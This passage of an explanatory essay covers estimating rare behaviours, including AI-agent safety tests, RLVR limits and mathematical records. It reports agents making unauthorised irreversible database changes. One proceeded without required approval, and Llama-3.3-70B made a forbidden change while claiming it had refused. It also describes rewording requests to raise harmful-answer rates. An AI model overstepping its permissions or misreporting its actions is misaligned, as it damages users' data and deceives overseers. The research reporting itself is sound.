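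Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, developed a method for estimating the probability of rare behavior using only the model's answers. They studied mostly meaningless prompts that cause a model to write more than 20,000 tokens or to repeat itself endlessly. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as long, and again keeps the top 10%. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If a third of the prompts pass 20,000 tokens after three rounds, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about one in 3,000.

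That is roughly what they found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, after 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 1.3 per cent. The method agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases where they compared the two, but they did not check it at much lower probabilities.

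### Damage that a single run misses

An AI agent that can change a company's records may do damage on one run and none on the next. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gave nine models 20 tasks in a simulated business database, repeated each task between 8 and 32 times, and analysed 2,128 runs. A program compared the database before and after each run to find irreversible changes that the task did not authorise.

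No model did damage on every run of any task. For the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage at least once during development of the test, a single run would have shown no damage 80 per cent of the time on average. For five combinations from models held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5 per cent, but Khurdi had decided in advance that fewer than eight would be too few to confirm the result.

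The 80 per cent is probably too low for agents that can do damage on a given task. A combination of agent and task that causes damage once in 100 runs has only an 8 per cent chance of showing it in eight runs, so most such combinations would be missing from the 13. Khurdi also designed the tasks to make damage fairly common, so its frequency here is weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary office work.

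Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on only one task, which required it to stop and wait for an approval. It went ahead without permission in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once. But 5 in 32 is an imprecise estimate, so the number needed could be anywhere from 8 to 55.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the auditor checks the wrong thing. In 12 of 16 runs of this task, Llama-3.3-70B made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused. An auditor who read only its messages would have counted those runs as safe.

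### When the extrapolation fails

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and attackers change their approach when a request fails. To see how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 per cent with the worst rewording.

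Eshra and colleagues found a similar effect when they generated the random prompts from a different model's vocabulary. Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote more than 20,000 tokens in response to 54.5 per cent of one set of prompts and 0.9 per cent of another. They therefore present their figures as comparisons under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

Angell and colleagues successfully predicted the worst risk among queries they had left out, but under easy conditions. They split the rephrased requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups, and the group they predicted was only a little over twice as large as the group they predicted from.

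A forecast can also fail because it rests on too few extreme values. With ten values, even the most efficient method would typically misjudge the slope of the line by about a third. In the invented example, the estimated rise in the top score per tenfold increase in queries would then range from 0.2 to 0.4, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 from 0.24 to 1.7 per cent. The ten values may also come from a part of the distribution where the line has not yet become straight, which is the same problem that makes a thin tail look like a ceiling. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond their data, but forecasting a billion queries from a thousand would require extrapolating over six.

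Even an accurate forecast applies only to the model that produced the data, as Claude Mythos Preview's success on the UK's simulated cyberattack showed. Further training also changes a model's distribution of results, and researchers disagree about whether sampling a model many times reveals how much that training can improve it.

### Do a base model's many tries limit what training can achieve?

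A **base model** is a language model after pre-training, before developers train it further for particular uses. One common kind of further training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or **RLVR**. The model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic checker grades them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained this way, allowing up to 1,024 tries per problem. On a single try, the trained versions were much better. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then overtook them, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. One training run on competition mathematics gave these results on the problems used for training:

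| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On similar problems left out of training, the one-try score rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, but the 256-try score fell from 69.1 to 63.9. In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did raise scores at every number of tries.

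This limit depends on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the right answer after astronomically many attempts, so their claim is about what a base model can do in a realistic number of attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that a model with hundreds of tries can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. They counted a correct answer only if another AI model also judged the reasoning correct. By that standard, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. But lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also found their pattern in programming, where guesses almost never pass the tests. When they read the base model's solutions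 to its hardest AIME 2024 problems, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could classify.

Chen and colleagues accept that the 256-try score usually falls, but argue that the model still gains new abilities. RLVR typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the success rate is probably around 1 in 8, so 256 tries would almost certainly have succeeded already. Further training on that problem cannot raise the 256-try score, but it can make the model's answers less varied, and the model may then lose rare solutions to other problems. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

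After training that concentrated on problems with few or no successes, the model's 256-try score matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is only three more problems. A model that fails a problem 256 times can still have a success rate of up to about 1 per cent on it, so some of the apparently new abilities may have already existed but not shown up in the first sample.

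Ordinary RLVR has difficulty with such problems because a common version scores each answer relative to the average of its group. If all eight answers in a group fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, all eight fail more than 99 per cent of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplied a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of what the trained model could solve, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated this over three rounds. The 256-try score rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over five starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This is evidence against a fixed limit on the model, but because the solutions came from outside, it is not evidence that reinforcement learning alone would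 have passed that limit.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which the strategies a model already knew affected how much reinforcement learning improved it. The researchers taught a very small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both ways, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. Models that knew one strategy levelled off at about 50 or 60 per cent, while models that knew both learned when to use each and exceeded 95 per cent. Reinforcement learning also made the existing strategies more reliable, but it produced no new ones.

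Part of the dispute is whether combining old skills counts as a new ability. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could combine skills into longer chains of reasoning if earlier training had taught each skill. *Composition-RL* (2026) improved scores by training on problems built from simpler ones, but it allowed at most 32 tries, too few to test the claim about hundreds of tries.

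Studies of the models' internals also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that became linked to reasoning only during training and interpreted them as new behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's answers without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. These findings can both be right because the studies measured different things.

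By late 2026, the evidence favoured a narrower claim than the original, namely that ordinary RLVR on small models mostly makes occasional successes reliable and can lose some of the rarest ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes those losses to training that settles on a wrong approach before any of the rare correct answers appear. The results of Chen and Cai and their colleagues cast doubt on whether the base model is a fixed limit for reinforcement learning in general. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

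If training mainly turns rare successes into common ones, a model's score over hundreds of tries can show early what its successor may do routinely. In the training run that Yue and colleagues tracked, the base model solved one problem in ten on a single try and two in three within 256 tries. Training raised the single-try score to more than four in ten.

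## How much should an unbroken record raise belief in a ceiling?

If a record is the best result possible, every later attempt will fail to beat it. But attempts also fail when better results are possible, so a run of failures supports a ceiling only to the extent that those failures would be unlikely under the other explanations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the probability of each explanation after the failures. It multiplies the explanation's probability before the failures by the chance of the failures if that explanation is true, then divides the result by the sum of these products for all the explanations.

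### Ten failures after 20 attempts

Suppose a record is the best of 20 attempts, and the next ten attempts fail to beat it. Before those ten failures, an observer gave a 20 per cent probability to the record being exactly at a ceiling, 40 per cent to attempts being i.i.d. with no ceiling, and 40 per cent to performers still improving with no ceiling, in which case each attempt would have a 20 per cent chance of setting a new record.

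Suppose the best of the first 20 attempts is still the record after 10 more. If the record is at a ceiling, those 10 attempts were certain not to beat it. If there is no ceiling there and the attempts are i.i.d., the chance that none of the 10 beats it is n/(n + m), where n = 20 and m = 10, which gives 20/30. If a trend keeps the chance of a new record at 20 per cent per attempt, the chance that all 10 fail is 0.8^10, or 10.7 per cent.

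| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of ten failures | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at the record | 20% | 100% | 0.200 | 39% |
| No trend, no ceiling | 40% | 66.7% | 0.267 | 52% |
| Trend, no ceiling | 40% | 10.7% | 0.043 | 8% |

Belief in a ceiling has almost doubled, but only the trend has become less believable. The most probable explanation is still that nobody is improving and nothing prevents a better result. The same calculation for other numbers of failures gives:

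| Failures so far | Ceiling at the record | No trend, no ceiling | Trend, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 10 | 39% | 52% | 8% |
| 30 | 55% | 44% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 75% | 25% | Almost 0% |

The probability of a trend becomes negligible after a few dozen failures, and from then on belief in a ceiling rises slowly. Each failure is weaker evidence than the one before, because the odds of a ceiling against i.i.d. attempts grow only in proportion to the total number of attempts. The observer would need about 740 failures to be 95 per cent sure of a ceiling. Somebody who began with 2 per cent on a ceiling and 98 per cent on i.i.d. attempts would need 960 failures to think the two equally likely.

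A starting belief of 20 per cent is high for many records. If results can take any of a thousand values, a ceiling could lie at any of them, and there is usually little reason to expect it at the record.

The answer also depends on how good the first 20 performers were. If they were weaker than today's, their 20 attempts might be equivalent to only five by today's performers. Without a trend or a ceiling, the chance that all ten later attempts would fail to break the record would then be 5/15, and belief in a ceiling would rise to 53 per cent. If the later performers were weaker, their failures would be less surprising and the case for a ceiling would weaken.

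### A ceiling above the record

*Finiteness of Record values and Alternative Asymptotic Theory of Records* (Lo, Sangaré and colleagues, 2019) proves that records in an i.i.d. series stop for good only if there is a finite ceiling and each attempt has some chance of landing exactly on it.

If attempts are i.i.d. draws from a continuous distribution, the chance of ten failures to break the record is 20/30 whether there is a ceiling well above the record or no ceiling, so the failures do not favour either possibility over the other. Suppose the observer splits the 40 per cent probability for i.i.d. attempts equally between the two. Each then rises from 20 to 26 per cent because the failures make the trend less believable.

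A ceiling exactly at the record would also produce ties. If each attempt has a one-in-20 chance of reaching the ceiling, the chance that ten attempts all fall short is 0.95^10, or 60 per cent, slightly less than the 67 per cent for i.i.d. attempts without a ceiling. If all ten did fall short, belief in a ceiling should therefore rise only to 28 per cent, and its odds against i.i.d. attempts should fall.

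Ties with the record can raise the odds of a ceiling much more than failures to break it do. Suppose four of the ten attempts tie the record, and that without a ceiling, half of the attempts that reached the record would have beaten it. The chance of all four stopping there without a ceiling is one in 16, so the ties multiply the odds of a ceiling by 16. If we ignore the ties and count only ten failures to break the record, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5. The ceiling may come from the scoring rather than the performers, as when several people get the maximum score on a test.

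### A model that uses the sizes of records

The comparison so far leaves out how far each record beat the last. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and Jonathan Lindbloom published a Bayesian model that uses these margins. It requires only the history of the record, not the results of failed attempts.

An analyst chooses a family of distributions, such as the normal, and treats its mean and spread as unknown. Each candidate distribution has a density f and a probability F(y) that an attempt falls below y. An attempt that set a record at y contributes a factor of f(y) to the probability of the history. An attempt that failed to beat the current record r contributes F(r). The product of these factors measures how well the candidate fits the history, and the analyst uses it to weight the candidates by Bayes' rule.

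Sevilla and Lindbloom tried the model on 100 simulated results from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Using only the record's history, the model gave a 17 per cent chance that the record would pass 13 by a later date, compared with 7 per cent under the true distribution. A forecast that allows for an unknown mean and standard deviation assigns a higher probability to extreme results.

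A statistical model can provide evidence of a ceiling only if the analyst allows for one. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so even a million failed attempts to break the record would only lower the estimate of its mean or spread.

Erdil and Sevilla later criticised this approach, which Sevilla had helped to create. Their main objection, which they raised against models of repeated random draws in general, was that the gaps between records did not lengthen as quickly as they would under such draws. Sevilla and Lindbloom had used their model to forecast athletic records, so the objection applies to those forecasts only if athletes also improved or became more numerous, as they did for much of the last century.

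Erdil and Sevilla also questioned the earlier work's assumption that the records themselves follow a Gumbel distribution. The power law they found for speedruns is closer to what would happen if the logarithms of the times followed one. A Gumbel distribution for raw times has no lower limit, so enough attempts would eventually produce a negative time. If the logarithms follow the distribution instead, times can approach zero but never reach it. Erdil and Sevilla thought this change might significantly affect the earlier results.

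### Good evidence without a proof

One record in mathematics has much better evidence for a ceiling than its age. The **Ramsey number** R(5,5) is the smallest number of people at a party that guarantees either five who all know one another or five who are all strangers. In 1989, Geoffrey Exoo found an arrangement of 42 people that avoids both, so R(5,5) is at least 43. Nobody has found one for 43 people, and *R(5,5) ≤ 46* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2024) proves that none exists for 46. The largest party that avoids both therefore has between 42 and 45 people.

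In *Subgraph Counting Identities and Ramsey Numbers* (1997), McKay and Radziszowski conjectured with Exoo that the largest valid party has 42 guests. Removing one guest from a valid party of 43 leaves a valid party of 42, so anyone with a complete list of valid parties of 42 could settle the question by trying to add a guest to each. As evidence, McKay and Radziszowski reported that none of the 656 such parties they had could take another guest.

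They then tested whether the list was complete. They had built it by removing three guests from a few known parties and adding three back in every possible way, repeating this until nothing new appeared. Exoo wrote a separate program that started from a random party of 30 and added guests one at a time. It produced 5,812 valid parties of 42, which included all 656 on the list and no others. A third method produced hundreds more, and over ten years of processor time went into searching near the known parties, but neither found a party that wasn't already on the list.

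Suppose the list lacked two parties that were identical except that acquaintances and strangers were swapped. If Exoo's program had been equally likely to find any party, the chance of missing both 5,812 times would be about one in 50 million. McKay and Radziszowski offered this kind of calculation only as an illustration, because they doubted that all parties were equally easy to find. If the missing two were each ten times harder to find than the rest, the chance of missing both would be about 17 per cent. All the random searches also built large parties from smaller ones, so they might have missed the same parties. Exoo did not join the conjecture that the list was complete.

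This is still far stronger evidence than 37 years without a better result. *Small Ramsey Numbers* (Radziszowski, 1994), a survey last revised in April 2026, still gives a range of 43 to 46 for R(5,5) and calls the evidence for 43 strong.

### How records respond to a new method

People have broken related records when they tried something new. The record for a Ramsey number is its best lower bound, which is one more than the size of the largest valid party anyone has found. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write search programs for many of these numbers. AlphaEvolve matched all nine of the small Ramsey numbers whose exact values mathematicians have proved, though for the two easiest the language model recalled the answer.

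Their table of results also contains 26 numbers whose exact values are unknown. AlphaEvolve improved the records for nine of them, including one record from 2006, and matched most of the rest. If a new method improves a third of the records that can be improved, its failure on a particular record should raise the odds of a ceiling there by a factor of only 1.5, the same as ten failures in the worked example. The true success rate is uncertain, because some of the 26 records may already be at their maximum and the table leaves out any number for which AlphaEvolve did worse than the old record.

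Even the new records could be far from the limit. Nagda and colleagues raised the lower bound for R(4,20) from 234 to 237 in March 2026, and *Ramsey number R(4, 20) ≥ 252* (2026) raised it by another 15 in August.

In a revision of his survey, Radziszowski remarks that the bound of 134 for R(6,8) may look weak but is not easy to improve. Six months later, *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026) raised it to 135 and raised the bound for R(8,10) from 343 to 345. An OpenAI coding agent wrote the search and ran it on one person's workstation and later on up to 76 processor cores, while the author suggested strategies. The agent found the first improvement for R(8,10) less than two hours after the author first asked it to improve a bound.

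A method's failure to beat a record is stronger evidence of a ceiling if the method usually finds better results where they exist. AlphaEvolve's success on the nine solved numbers is some evidence that it does, but those are the smallest cases. Nagda and colleagues also found that a search program that worked for one number did not seem to work for others.

### A guess from age that turned out to be right

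A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The fifth **Busy Beaver** value is the most steps that a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take on an initially blank tape before it stops. A contest in 1983 produced a machine that took 134,467 steps, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that took 47,176,870.

In 2020, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that this was the maximum, because nobody had found a better machine in 30 years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that he was right. The proof settles whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it in 2024. Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

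Before the proof, researchers had better evidence than the record's age. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev released a program that he said had settled all but 43 of the machines. If it was correct, any machine that beat the record had to be one of the 43. But the program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code, so others struggled to check it.

Running the remaining machines for longer would not have proved that the record was the ceiling, because one of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before entering an endless loop. The proof had to show that this machine never stops, whereas breaking the record would have required only one machine that stopped after more than 47,176,870 steps.

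A proof that no better result exists rules out both explanations without a ceiling, whatever one believed beforehand. A proven bound above the record, like 46 for R(5,5), only narrows the range where the ceiling could be. A physical argument does the same if its assumptions hold.

### What to report with a claim of a ceiling

Readers can use their own prior belief in a ceiling, but whoever claims there is one needs to give them the evidence, starting with the number of attempts made before and after the record. That number includes failed and unpublished attempts, so readers cannot work it out from the record's age or from a table that lists only successes.

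Anyone making the claim should also explain how the attempts depend on one another. In the search for R(5,5), McKay and Radziszowski made over 65 million valid parties of 42 by extending 100 fragments of known ones. All 65 million were copies of parties already on the list, but they are much weaker evidence that the list is complete than their number suggests, because they all started from those 100 fragments. The 5,812 parties that Exoo's program built from random starts are better evidence.

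Ten quick attempts may be weaker evidence of a ceiling than one serious attempt, so readers also need to know how much effort went into each, including computing time, money and skill. They need to know, too, whether the same effort finds the best result on problems where that result is already known.

The conditions define what the ceiling applies to. For a race, they include the shoes and the rules. For an AI benchmark, they include the models, tools, time limits and scoring. A claim that present models cannot score above 80 per cent within a certain token limit is much narrower than a claim that no AI can, and much easier to support.

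Finally, anyone who claims a ceiling should name a result that would refute it. A valid party of 43 people would refute the conjecture that R(5,5) is 43, and a computer could check all 962,598 groups of five in it almost instantly. A new valid party of 42 would not refute the conjecture, but it would weaken the main argument for the conjecture by showing that the list of 656 was incomplete. McKay and Radziszowski encouraged readers to look for a new party of 42 and proposed the search as a benchmark for new methods.
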